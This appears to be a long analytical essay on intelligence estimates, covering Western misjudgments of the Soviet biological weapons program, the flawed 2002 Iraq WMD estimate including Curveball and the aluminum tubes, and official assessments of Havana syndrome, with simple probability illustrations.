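Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected in October 1989. After he had been debriefed for several months, the American and British governments protested to the Soviet Union on 15 May 1990. They did so privately because they did not want to weaken the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

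Biopreparat and the commission that oversaw Soviet weapons development wrote the reply themselves. Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat now better known as Ken Alibek, took it to the deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov. Karpov told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true."

The CISSM slides name only four men who knew everything at that time: Gorbachev, the defense minister, the head of the KGB and the party secretary for the defense industry. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, was not one of them and had trouble getting information for his talks with the Americans. A Western agency that had read all his cables might therefore have believed the denials.

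A British and American team first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and their hosts still lied to them about what they saw. Alibek defected in 1992. That April Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed that the Soviet program had existed and ordered an end to it. In September Russia signed a joint statement with the United States and Britain, admitting the treaty violation and promising access to military sites. Yeltsin also conceded that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

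Western experts visited Biopreparat's sites but never got the promised access to the main military ones. Russian negotiators insisted on agreeing on definitions and procedures first, and demanded visits to American military laboratories overseas. Zilinskas writes that under Vladimir Putin, high-level Russian officials again claimed that the Soviet program had been purely defensive.

The defectors were imperfect sources. Zilinskas points out that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know about top-level decisions, including the plans for using the weapons. Some claims also grew over time, and Western experts came to believe some that were exaggerated. Davis wrote in 1999 that the Soviet Union had long-range missiles with biological warheads available for launch before 1985. Leitenberg and Zilinskas later concluded that the Soviet Union had never completed such a system for the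 missile usually named, and according to the CISSM slides, Alibek had not mentioned one in his debriefings.

### What Western governments thought at the time

Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists for their 2012 history and also assessed what Western intelligence services had known. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the book, reports that they judged this intelligence "relatively thin" before 1972, "meager and often of dubious value" in the 1970s, and only slightly better in the 1980s.

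| Date | What Western governments thought or did | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| After 1972 | Closed intelligence desks and cut budgets for biological weapons | The Soviet program was expanding, and Biopreparat started in 1973–74 |
| 1979 | A senior British official called the biological threat nebulous | Biopreparat was about five years old, and a military institute had just caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak |
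| 1981 | US officials accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins, known as "yellow rain", for use in Southeast Asia | The Soviet program did not produce those toxins |
| January 1984 | The US government reported to Congress that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty | Correct |
| May 1990 | The United States and Britain protested about the program Pasechnik had described | Correct, although Soviet leaders had been discussing how to destroy their stockpiles since 1986 |

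Almost six years before Pasechnik defected, the American government had therefore correctly concluded that the Soviet Union was cheating, but it did not know how large the program was or how it was organized. It had also made the yellow rain accusation, so a skeptic who thought that charge was weak had some reason to doubt the correct charge of cheating too.

Western governments also knew little about the efforts to wind down the program. The Politburo began planning to destroy the stockpiles because negotiations over chemical weapons had raised the prospect of foreign inspectors visiting Soviet sites. Officials set an 18-month timetable but dragged the process out into 1990, and advanced research continued throughout. The possibility of inspections seems to have influenced the Soviet leadership more than years of American protests did.

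### Why they missed so much

Zabrocka (2013), in *Under the Microscope*, a Stanford thesis, used declassified American documents to study why US intelligence underestimated the program. She concludes that the main cause was the dual-use nature of biology, because analysts could not tell legitimate research from weapons work. She also finds that biological weapons had a low priority and that analysts assumed the Soviets thought as they did (mirror imaging), but she treats both as results of the ambiguity of dual-use research.

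Bayes' rule shows how little dual-use evidence can change an estimate. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a weapons program at 20% and then sees a large new microbiology plant. If a country with a weapons program would have such a plant 90% of the time, and a country with an ordinary drug industry 80% of the time, the sighting raises the estimate only to 22%. (The percentages are made up.) Pictures of more plants would help very little, because the same drug industry could explain them all.

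Davis puts more weight on governments' priorities. He blames "nuclear blindness", by which he means that they cared only about explosive power. Experienced staff retired or moved to other jobs after 1969, and Nixon's announcement left the impression that biological weapons did not work well, although the American program had produced usable ones.

Sverdlovsk got governments' attention in 1979, and American officials spent much of the next decade protesting about it, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that the intelligence improved only slightly in the 1980s. The breakthrough came when Pasechnik chose to defect. This favors Zabrocka's explanation, because the intelligence should have improved greatly once governments paid attention if neglect had been the main problem. However, expertise takes years to rebuild, and a service with more people on the subject might have found a defector like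 Pasechnik sooner.

Her evidence may be unrepresentative, however. Leitenberg and Zilinskas say an unknown number of reports on the Soviet program are still classified. An agency can more easily release a vague report than one that would expose a good source, so the declassified documents may make analysts look more uncertain than they were.

Ambiguity also can't explain why analysts leaned toward "no", since it should have left them unsure. In 2002, American analysts interpreted ambiguous evidence about alleged mobile laboratories in Iraq as a sign of guilt. The difference must have come from what analysts already believed, and mirror imaging is a good candidate for the Soviet case. Americans had just given up biological weapons as not worth having, and it was natural for them to assume the Soviets would agree.

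Better reasoning about Soviet military needs might not have helped either. In 1971 a group of leading Soviet scientists wrote to the party's Central Committee to promote the military uses of modern biology. Leitenberg thinks they really wanted money for molecular genetics, a field in which their country had fallen behind. He still cannot say whom the Soviet military planned to attack with the weapons. Judging motives worked fairly well for nuclear weapons, but an analyst who asked what the Soviet Union would gain from biological weapons might have found no good answer and wrongly concluded that it had no program.

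### Soviet suspicions of the United States

The Soviets, for their part, wrongly believed that the United States had kept its biological weapons. According to Davis, they did not think the Americans would be so foolish as to give them up, and they regarded the treaty as a worthless piece of paper. Soviet military scientists were told that the Americans were cheating and that their job was to defend the motherland. KGB officers told Biopreparat's staff much the same, but never showed them any evidence.

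This was also mirror imaging, since Soviet leaders planned to break the treaty and assumed that the Americans would do the same. The United States destroyed its stocks by mid-1971 and invited senior Soviet officials to see its converted facilities, but they dismissed the offer.

American intelligence had given the Soviets some false grounds for suspicion. From 1964, the FBI and the US Army ran Operation Shocker, a deception about chemical weapons. Other operations fed the Soviets misleading information about American biological research, some of it through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the Americans. After November 1969, the Americans added the false story that the United States still had a secret biological weapons program.

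Few people in the US government seem to have known about this. In mid-1971 the FBI described the operation to a group at the State Department, and one participant alerted the National Security Council. The operation ended that year. Leitenberg does not know whether the Americans sent the Soviets any message to correct the story.

The dates fit the idea that the deception encouraged the Soviet expansion. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that, according to Leitenberg and Zilinskas, Soviet officials appear to have increased production of at least one weapon because they thought the Americans were making it too. Leitenberg and Zilinskas write that this "may have led" to a massive expansion of that part of the program, and they call the deception "a horrendous mistake".

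Leitenberg's slides are more cautious. He found no mention of the American deception in any available Politburo document or in any version of the scientists' 1971 memorandum, and none of his informants had heard of it. This is only moderate evidence that the deception was unimportant. Zilinskas notes that the official Soviet documents remain classified, so scholars have seen very few of them, and Biopreparat's staff would not normally have known what Soviet spies were reporting. But if the deception had been important, accounts of the 1971 decision would be the most likely place to find a mention of it.

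Soviet leaders also continued to believe in an American biological weapons program long after the deception had ended. In May 1990 the party secretary for the defense industry told Gorbachev in a memo that the United States had one too, and Gorbachev repeated the charge to Western leaders. A false story from around 1970 probably did not sustain that belief for 20 years by itself. The deception most likely strengthened an existing suspicion and gave Soviet officials a convenient argument for something they already wanted to do.

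### Leitenberg on exaggerated threats

Western governments became much more worried about biological weapons because of the discovery of the Soviet program, the exposure of Iraq's program, and the anthrax letters mailed to American politicians and journalists in 2001. *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (Leitenberg, 2005), by the scholar who documented the Soviet program, argued that officials were now exaggerating the danger from terrorists. The US government had committed almost $30 billion to biodefense in four years with hardly any analysis of the threat.

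He had evidence about both states and terrorists. The official American count of countries with offensive programs had fallen from a peak of 13 in mid-2001 to nine or ten. Of the two groups that had tried most seriously to produce biological weapons, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had failed and al-Qaida had apparently not begun laboratory work. Many official planning exercises nevertheless assumed skills far beyond those of any known terrorist group.

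Leitenberg also compared bioterrorism with malaria, tuberculosis and AIDS, which together killed about five million people a year. Past deaths can be a poor guide to rare disasters, but the expected toll from bioterrorism is lower even under quite pessimistic assumptions. A 1% chance each year of an attack that killed ten million people would mean an expected 100,000 deaths a year, one-fiftieth of the toll from the three diseases. How best to spend money is a separate question that depends on how many deaths each extra dollar would prevent.

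The people Leitenberg was criticizing thought the danger was much greater. In January 2005 William Frist, the majority leader of the US Senate, called biological threats the greatest existential threat in the world and predicted an "inevitable" attack within ten years. Tara O'Toole, who ran a biosecurity center at the University of Pittsburgh, called bioterrorism one of the most pressing problems on the planet. Davis had made a more general case for worrying in 1999, arguing that governments had repeatedly refused to "think the unthinkable" and that adversaries had outmaneuvered them as a result.

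Frist's forecast was wrong. By January 2015 there had been a few poisoned letters, which killed nobody, but no major biological attack. This shows that "inevitable" was a bad description of the evidence, but not that the risk was tiny. Even with a 5% chance of a major attack each year, ten years without one would happen about 60% of the time. The worst biological disaster since the forecast was the COVID-19 pandemic. Reuters notes that most scientists think the virus came from animals, although some have suggested a laboratory leak.

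The 2001 anthrax letters were the strongest evidence against Leitenberg's view, and he acknowledged the difficulty. The quality of the material showed what a skilled person could do, but he wrote that nobody could say what it meant for international terrorism until investigators found the sender. In 2008 the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory. That conclusion supports Leitenberg's doubts about foreign terrorist groups, but it also means that a single insider could produce lethal anthrax, which Aum Shinrikyo had failed to do. Leitenberg's survey predates AI models that can help with science, so it can't settle whether current forecasts of AI-enabled biological attacks are right.

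### Official findings in 2025 and 2026

The US State Department (2025), in its annual report on arms control compliance, assessed four countries' biological activities.

| Country | Finding | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | "Maintains" an offensive program and is violating the treaty | Key military sites remain closed to outsiders |
| North Korea | Has an offensive program and is violating the treaty | Credits it with the ability to produce agents, but does not say that it has a stockpile |
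| Iran | Has not abandoned its intention to do offensive research | "Unknown" whether its leaders have ordered officials to keep a weapons option open |
| China | Had a program from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, and some later research raises concerns | Not enough information to determine whether it eliminated the old program |

The department stated its uncertainty most clearly for China and Iran, where it separated what it thought had happened from what it could not determine. It admitted that it still had difficulty telling permitted research from prohibited research in Iran, the same dual-use problem that Zabrocka found in the Soviet documents. The department also judged that China can "probably" use publicly available AI tools to advance work relevant to biological weapons, but it did not say whether it was using the intelligence agencies' likelihood scale.

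The department's findings on Russia and North Korea use the word "assesses", which marks them as judgments, but they include no probability or level of confidence. For Russia, the public evidence consists mainly of incomplete declarations, continued secrecy and the renovation of a military institute that once worked on the Soviet program. A secretive government without a biological weapons program might do all of these things. The department notes that further information may exist at a higher classification, so readers have to decide how far to trust evidence they cannot see.

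Independent scholars have been less certain than the US government. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in 2012 that Russia might still have parts of an offensive program, but that things might also be "better than might be feared", because nobody outside knew what the military institutes had been doing since 1992. In 2016 Zilinskas went further, writing that elements of the Soviet program continue in Russia. A forecaster without access to secrets should probably consider a Russian program more likely than not, because the US government is confident and Russia lied about an earlier program. But the public evidence alone does not justify near-certainty.

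The department's list has also become shorter. In 2005 it named six countries as possessing or pursuing biological arms, according to the magazine Arms Control Today. Cuba and Syria were on that list but received no country assessment in 2025. Because "possessing or pursuing" is a loose category, the number of actual programs may have fallen by less than the lists suggest.

Russia rejects the American findings. When an earlier edition of the report came out in April 2021, the Russian foreign ministry called it "information noise" that lacked conclusive evidence, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. Russia has also accused the United States. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Russian defense ministry cited newly released American documents as proof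 of military biological work at US-funded laboratories in Ukraine. The ministry said the documents included a map of laboratories that studied dangerous pathogens. Public health laboratories also study dangerous pathogens, so such a map would not show that anyone was making weapons.

China has not confirmed the American suspicions either. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, restates the country's support for a complete ban, and the State Department notes that China has never disclosed that it had an offensive program.

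The treaty had 189 member states by December 2025 but has no inspectors to investigate these claims. American and Soviet negotiators took verification out of the British draft more than half a century ago, and the United States rejected a draft agreement on verification in 2001. According to CBW Events, which tracks the treaty's meetings, compliance and verification were still among the topics for a working group scheduled to meet in Geneva in August 2026.

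## Iraq's weapons and the 2002 estimate

In October 2002, five months before the United States invaded Iraq, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. They were wrong on all three counts. No other overestimate is as well documented, because investigators later had access to Iraq's sites and scientists and to the analysts' files. In the 1990s, the same agencies had discovered that they had twice underestimated Iraq's weapons programs.

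### The surprises of 1991 and 1995

In November 1990, shortly before the first Gulf War, US analysts thought Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated program. After the war, inspectors and defectors revealed a program much larger and closer to a bomb than any agency had thought. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 report by the presidential commission on weapons of mass destruction (the WMD Commission), calls the discovery humbling and says it strongly influenced later estimates.

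Before the war, the agencies had also thought that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 liters of biological agents. In early 1995, United Nations inspectors confronted Iraqi officials with evidence of imports far too large for the country's civilian laboratories. That August, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who headed Iraq's weapons programs, defected. Iraq then admitted to making about 30,000 liters and filling bombs and missile warheads. The program began in 1974, according to Leitenberg.

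Analysts reasonably concluded that Iraq was good at hiding things, so a lack of evidence should reassure them less than before. Iraq's 1995 admissions, however, were about weapons made before 1991. The admissions proved that Iraqi officials had lied about the past, and analysts took them as a sign that the lying continued. But Iraq became more cooperative on nuclear matters after Kamil's defection.

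For several years the agencies' estimates remained fairly cautious. In 1997 analysts thought Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, but admitted they could not tell whether it had already started. Inspectors left in 1998. In December 2000 analysts still saw no major steps toward a new nuclear program, and through 2001 they saw no evidence of large-scale chemical weapons production.

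### What the agencies judged in October 2002

Members of the Senate Intelligence Committee requested a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons in September 2002, during the debate about attacking Iraq. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, part of the committee's 2004 report, U.S. intelligence agencies had never produced one devoted to that subject. They finished the new estimate by early October.

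The table compares the main judgments in the National Intelligence Council's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) with the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion.

| Subject | What the agencies judged | Confidence | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Iraq had them, had resumed production and probably held 100 to 500 metric tons | High that it had them | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stocks in 1991, with no credible sign of later production |
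| Biological weapons | Iraq had them, and had mobile factories | High that it had them | Iraq destroyed its weapons soon after the 1991 war and had no mobile factories |
| Nuclear weapons | Iraq had none yet, but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | The program ended in 1991 |
| Missiles | Iraq had some that exceeded United Nations range limits | High | Correct |

The agencies had low confidence in their judgments about when Saddam would use such weapons and whether he would share them with al-Qaida.

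The agencies also had high confidence that they were failing to detect parts of the Iraqi programs. No search could have refuted this, because analysts could say that anything inspectors failed to find was in the undetected part. In the same document, the agencies admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programs, which should have made high confidence hard to justify.

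Three agencies recorded dissents. The State Department's intelligence bureau believed that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to get them, but it thought the evidence was too weak to show a comprehensive program and refused to predict when Iraq might have a weapon. The Department of Energy disagreed with the majority about a purchase of aluminum tubes. Air Force intelligence thought Iraq's new drones were mainly for reconnaissance. The dissenters were closer to the truth than the majority, but none disputed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

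The public version of the estimate was more confident than the classified one. The classified text began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programs, but the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), released that October, left out "We judge that". The White House did not publish the classified key judgments until July 2003, after the invasion. A year later the CIA released a copy of the full estimate to the National Security Archive (2004) with text on 14 of its 93 pages.

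### Curveball

The claim about mobile biological factories came almost entirely from an Iraqi chemical engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball. German intelligence officers questioned him and passed the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which circulated almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The Germans refused to give the Americans direct access to him.

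The DIA did not try to check whether he was honest. Its officers saw their job as passing on his information and left analysts to judge his credibility. The analysts could check only whether his story was consistent and technically plausible. It was both, but a trained engineer could also have invented a plausible story.

As the reports accumulated, analysts became more definite. In December 2000 they wrote that they could not confirm that Iraq had produced biological agents. By October 2001 they judged that Iraq was still producing at least three agents, and in September 2002 the CIA's director, George Tenet, told senators "we know" that Iraq had mobile production units. Three other sources had each given the agencies one report. The DIA had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but never withdrew his report, so analysts began using it again in July. Another took back his claim in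 2003.

In the estimate, analysts attributed the claim about mobile factories to multiple sources. Suppose an analyst starts at 50% and each independent source triples the odds that the factories exist. Three such sources raise the probability to 96%. If all three are repeating one man's story, the probability should rise only to 75%, and if that man is lying, it should stay at 50%.

There was also evidence against Curveball. Satellite pictures showed a wall across the path that he said the trailers used, but analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put it up temporarily as a deception. A CIA division chief said that a representative of the intelligence service handling Curveball told him over lunch in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. Officers from that division argued in December against relying on him, but the CIA's biological weapons analyst defended his reports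 as detailed and technically accurate, and apparently won.

Secretary of State Colin Powell used the claims in his speech to the United Nations on 5 February 2003. The WMD Commission found no sign that CIA leaders had told him of the doubts about them. Tenet told the commission that he had not heard of the doubts until well after the main fighting ended. In *The Curveball Saga* (Drogin and Goetz, 2005), German officials say they had told the Americans that the information was "not proven".

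After the war, investigators learned that Curveball had lost his government job in 1995, the year he said the mobile program began there. He also claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident in 1998, but travel records showed that he was abroad at the time. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004 and withdrew his reports that May. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* reports that CIA analysts who wanted the agency to admit its mistake had to leave their jobs.

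### The aluminum tubes

In March 2001 US intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminum tubes. CIA analysts thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were for artillery rockets.

The tubes were dual-use, and everyone agreed they could work in centrifuges. The CIA stressed this agreement to policymakers, but the important question was which use suited the tubes better. Analysts could have answered it with information available at the time. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and were made of the same metal as the tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

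The CIA was more confident because the Army's experts on conventional weapons thought it highly unlikely that the tubes were for rockets. But the Army's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rockets, which the Department of Energy had published in August 2001. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

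Other clues were just as weak. Analysts took the price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign that the purchase was a high priority, but an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for tubes without the strict specifications. When the Iraqis said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story, although an innocent government would have said the same thing.

The IAEA, whose inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, concluded before the war that the tubes were probably for rockets, and the Iraq Survey Group later agreed. The group did find it odd that Iraqi engineers were accepting lower-quality local tubes for their rockets while still trying to buy better ones abroad, but it attributed this largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and fear of senior officials.

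The Department of Energy was right about the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. It relied on Iraq's other dual-use purchases and on reports that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger. Those reports turned out to be based on forged documents, which the IAEA identified as forgeries as soon as it reviewed them. One document referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. The department's analyst later admitted that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its program.

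### Trucks and chemical weapons

Analysts concluded that Iraq was producing new chemical weapons mainly because satellite pictures showed tanker trucks at ammunition depots. Iraq had used trucks of that type to move chemical weapons in the 1980s. Analysts inferred that the trucks were carrying chemical weapons again, that Iraq had therefore distributed the weapons to its forces, and that it must have restarted production. Even if each inference had an 80% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were right, the chance that all three were right would be 51%.

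The apparent increase in activity also came partly from satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites, which more than doubled from 2001 through 2002. The analysts did not know how much coverage had grown, so they mistook additional pictures for additional activity. The trucks were probably doing ordinary military maintenance and supply work.

Curveball's reports also affected the judgment about chemical weapons. One senior analyst told the WMD Commission that the chemical weapons team had been drifting toward the view that Iraq did not have much of a program, but that Curveball's reports pushed them the other way. The team reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. The commission uses the term "layering" for building one judgment on another without carrying forward the uncertainty in the first.

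### Why analysts took missing evidence as concealment

Saddam had ordered his weapons secretly destroyed in 1991, after inspections proved more intrusive than he expected. He wanted the United Nations to lift its economic sanctions, but he also did not want Iran to learn how weak he was. Iraq therefore kept obstructing inspectors even though it had little left to hide, and it could not prove that it had destroyed the weapons because it had not documented the destruction.

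Probably only six or seven senior officials knew that Saddam had halted the weapons programs. His generals were surprised when he told them in late 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons, and some still believed in March 2003 that he had a hidden stock. Even a well-placed spy in the Iraqi army could therefore have sincerely reported that the weapons existed. The Iraq Survey Group also concluded that Saddam meant to resume at least his chemical program once sanctions ended, so analysts were partly right about his intentions.

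The analysts' reasoning was harder to defend. A CIA memorandum about the mobile factories said that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden" (UNSCOM was the United Nations inspection body). But those searches were at least some evidence that there was nothing to find. The commission found that analysts had reversed the burden of proof by requiring evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons. Several sources said before the war that Iraq had none, and one added that it would never admit this because doing so would be suicidal in the Middle East. American intelligence officers tended to dismiss such reports as disinformation.

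In 12 years the agencies produced no paper on the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his weapons. The senior intelligence officer for the region said it would have been very hard to publish one, even as a formal devil's advocate exercise. In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee also blamed groupthink, and concluded that most of the estimate's major judgments were overstated or not supported by the underlying intelligence reports.

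### Would better analysis have changed the answer?

The political scientist Robert Jervis argues in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2011) that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would not have changed their conclusion. Iraq had built and used chemical weapons, lied about its programs and obstructed inspectors. Hidden weapons explained this behavior better than the truth did, since few people would expect a ruler to destroy his weapons and then act as if he still had them. The commission largely agreed, finding the initial suspicion reasonable but the certainty unjustified.

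If the agencies had still concluded that Iraq probably had the weapons, but with only 70% confidence, policymakers would have had a stronger reason to let the inspectors continue.

Jervis's argument is weaker for the nuclear judgment. The commission concluded that a fair reading of the technical evidence suggested the tubes were for rockets, and that the remaining evidence was not persuasive without them. An analyst who accepted both findings should have agreed with the State Department's dissent.

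It is also weaker for the months after the estimate, when inspectors were back in Iraq and finding no weapons programs. By the formula for silence, an 80% estimate should fall to 67% if inspectors had a 50% chance of finding a real program, and to 29% if they had a 90% chance. Their actual chance is unknown, but analysts should have revised their estimates whatever it was. Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, is puzzled that neither American nor British intelligence did this in the last month before the war. He suspects that American intelligence officers realized by the end of 2002 that war was coming regardless, and stopped doing serious, unbiased work.

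That nearly concedes a point to his critics, who blame political pressure. The commission found no evidence that such pressure had changed the assessments, and analysts universally denied that it had. But the Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that the commission could not tell whether White House pressure had caused the problem, because it had examined only the agencies' performance. Rovner (2012) argues that pressure from policymakers led the agencies to turn worst-case scenarios into estimates.

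The timing gives each side some support. Analysts began raising their biological estimate in 2000, before George W. Bush became president, and the CIA decided in 2001 that the tubes were for centrifuges. Other countries' intelligence services also believed that Iraq had banned weapons. But the large increase in the chemical estimate came in 2002, when war was already likely. Analysts told the commission that they had leaned toward the worst case because American troops might soon face these weapons, but they did not explain this in the estimate. Political pressure probably didn't cause the original mistake, but the approaching war seems to have made analysts less willing to express doubt.

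Investigations like these also have a built-in bias toward failures. Jervis points out that if Saddam had had active programs, few people would have noticed that the agencies were too certain or exaggerated the reliability of their sources. British intelligence, for instance, judged one source credible while noting that the chemical weapon he described closely resembled a fictional one in the film *The Rock*. Nobody knows how often equally poor reasoning has led to correct estimates, so the flaws found in the Iraq case are a poor guide to how often such flaws cause failure.

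### The reforms

Many of the reforms addressed specific mistakes over Iraq. In September 2004 the CIA began giving analysts fuller descriptions of its human sources. The DIA started attaching warnings to reports from known fabricators. The agencies' human intelligence collectors joined the drafting of national estimates from the beginning, so that someone involved would know about a source's problems. A 2004 law required the agencies to set up ways of considering alternative explanations.

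The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) made 74 recommendations. The commission wanted groups of analysts whose job was to argue against the prevailing view, but warned that these groups should not argue only for a harder line, as Team B had done in 1976.

In 2007 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, whose 2015 revision contains the seven likelihood bands. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain any change from an earlier judgment and report significant disagreements between agencies. A companion directive, number 206, covers the citation of sources. Under these rules, analysts would have had to explain in the 2002 estimate why "could have" biological weapons had become "has", a change based mostly on Curveball's claims.

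Even with rules on sourcing, analysts who depend on another country's informant still have to judge him without direct access. Hansen (2011), in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, notes that the United States again relied heavily on a foreign service in 2007, when Israel supplied much of the intelligence on a secret Syrian reactor.

The rules on dissent and uncertainty would have made less difference, because the 2002 estimate already contained prominent dissents and many caveats. One important caveat, on page 13, was that the agencies knew even less about Iraq's nuclear program than they had before the Gulf War. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* repeats a report that neither Bush nor his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, read the whole estimate at the time. War on the Rocks objects more broadly that better analytic methods are attractive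 because agencies can adopt them without changing how the government makes decisions.

Policymakers also chose which intelligence to use. *Issues for the US Intelligence Community* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), a review of the failure by former intelligence officers, found that policymakers had deferred to the agencies' mistaken analysis of Iraq's weapons but ignored their accurate political analysis, including the warning that Iraq would be very hard to govern after Saddam.

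## Technologies that may be physically impossible

Experts disagree about whether some technologies are possible at all. American doctors, physicists and intelligence officers have argued for years about whether an energy weapon injured US officials. In the early 2000s, a chemist and an engineer argued about whether tiny machines could build objects molecule by molecule, as some AI catastrophe scenarios assume. By contrast, the 2002 argument over Iraq was only about whether it had chemical weapons and atomic bombs, because nobody doubted that those weapons could work.

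### Havana syndrome from 2016 to 2024

In late 2016 American diplomats in Havana began reporting vertigo, severe headaches and other symptoms like those of a head injury, often after a sudden loud sound or a feeling of pressure in the ears. Hundreds of officials later reported similar episodes in other countries and in the United States. Many of them believe that Russia attacked them with a weapon that emits pulses of radio-frequency energy, which includes microwaves. The US government uses the neutral term "anomalous health incidents".

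In December 2020, a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine told the State Department that pulsed radio-frequency energy was the most plausible cause of Havana Syndrome among those it had considered, which also included chemicals, infections and psychological causes. David Relman, the Stanford physician who led the committee, said in CBS News' *U.S. military tested device that may be tied to Havana Syndrome* that this finding applied to only a subset of the cases.

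The most plausible explanation on a list may still be improbable. If the committee had given radio waves a 20% chance and each of the other three causes 10%, radio waves would have ranked first, but there would have been a 50% chance that the real cause wasn't on the list.

Relman also led an expert panel for the intelligence agencies. In 2022, the panel reported that pulsed electromagnetic energy could "plausibly" explain some of the cases. International Intrigue's *Another twist in the Havana Syndrome saga* adds that the panel thought ultrasound a less plausible cause, and that the cases did not meet most of the criteria for an illness with psychological origins. The panel studied possible causes, not who might be responsible.

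In March 2023, most of the intelligence agencies judged it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary had caused the incidents. Fortune (2023) reported that investigators had exhaustively studied roughly two dozen of the hardest cases without linking any to an attack. They also found "no credible evidence" that any adversary had a weapon that could cause the symptoms.

These judgments are compatible, because radio waves could cause the symptoms even if no state had ever used them that way. But the disagreement was also partly about physics. According to CBS News, the CIA believed that a microwave weapon would need enormous power and be as big as a truck, which made secret attacks on people in hotels and homes seem very unlikely. Relman said the agency's experts had told his panel that nothing in the scientific literature supported the effects the panel was considering.

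The CIA's argument depends on how microwaves cause harm. A weapon that worked by heating tissue would need a lot of power, but Relman's panels thought that pulses might affect the nervous system without heating it. If they were right, the CIA ruled out one kind of microwave weapon and mistakenly concluded that it had ruled out all of them. Its doubts about the physics would then have made it too confident that no adversary had such a weapon.

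The medical evidence mostly supported the skeptics. In March 2024 the National Institutes of Health published two studies that compared more than 80 affected people with healthy volunteers. Researchers found no significant differences in brain scans or most clinical tests, although the affected group had more fatigue, depression and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. An earlier University of Pennsylvania study had reported differences in the brain.

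The NIH results are good evidence against a weapon that leaves lasting damage in most of the people who reported an incident, but much weaker evidence against one that injured only a few of them. If a weapon had injured five of the 80 and the others had ordinary illnesses, the averages would hardly have changed. Doctors also examined some patients long after their symptoms began. That August the NIH stopped the research because an internal investigation found that some participants felt pressured to take part.

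By contrast, a House intelligence subcommittee concluded in December 2024 that it was "increasingly likely" that a foreign adversary was behind some of the incidents, the Miami Herald reported. In findings published by the House Intelligence Committee, the subcommittee also accused the agencies of obstructing its investigation.

### The agencies split in January 2025

The agencies separated the questions most clearly in the National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024* (2025). Of the seven unnamed agencies that took part, five kept their earlier view, with moderate or moderate-to-high confidence. The other two changed their views because of new reports that foreign research on directed-energy weapons was progressing.

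| Question | Five agencies | The two that changed their minds |
|---|---|---|
| Does a foreign actor have a device that could cause such symptoms? | Very unlikely | "Likely" according to one, a "roughly even chance" according to the other |
| Has a foreign actor used one on any of the people who reported symptoms? | Very unlikely | A "roughly even chance" according to one, unlikely according to the other |

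Both dissenting agencies had low confidence in their overall judgments. One of them thought there was an even chance that somebody had built a weapon, but that it was unlikely anyone had used it in these incidents. The Washington Times (2026) later missed this distinction and wrote that two agencies saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor was causing the problems, when only the other dissenting agency did.

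All seven agencies agreed that years of investigation had produced no compelling intelligence linking a foreign actor to any particular incident. The five in the majority said that if an adversary had caused a few of the incidents, it had most likely used a known type of harassment device rather than a novel weapon. So doubting that a novel weapon is physically possible doesn't rule out an attack with a known device.

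On the standard American likelihood scale, "very unlikely" means 5–20%. A 20% chance that a hostile state has a new weapon would be alarming, but most press coverage treated "very unlikely" as almost a denial.

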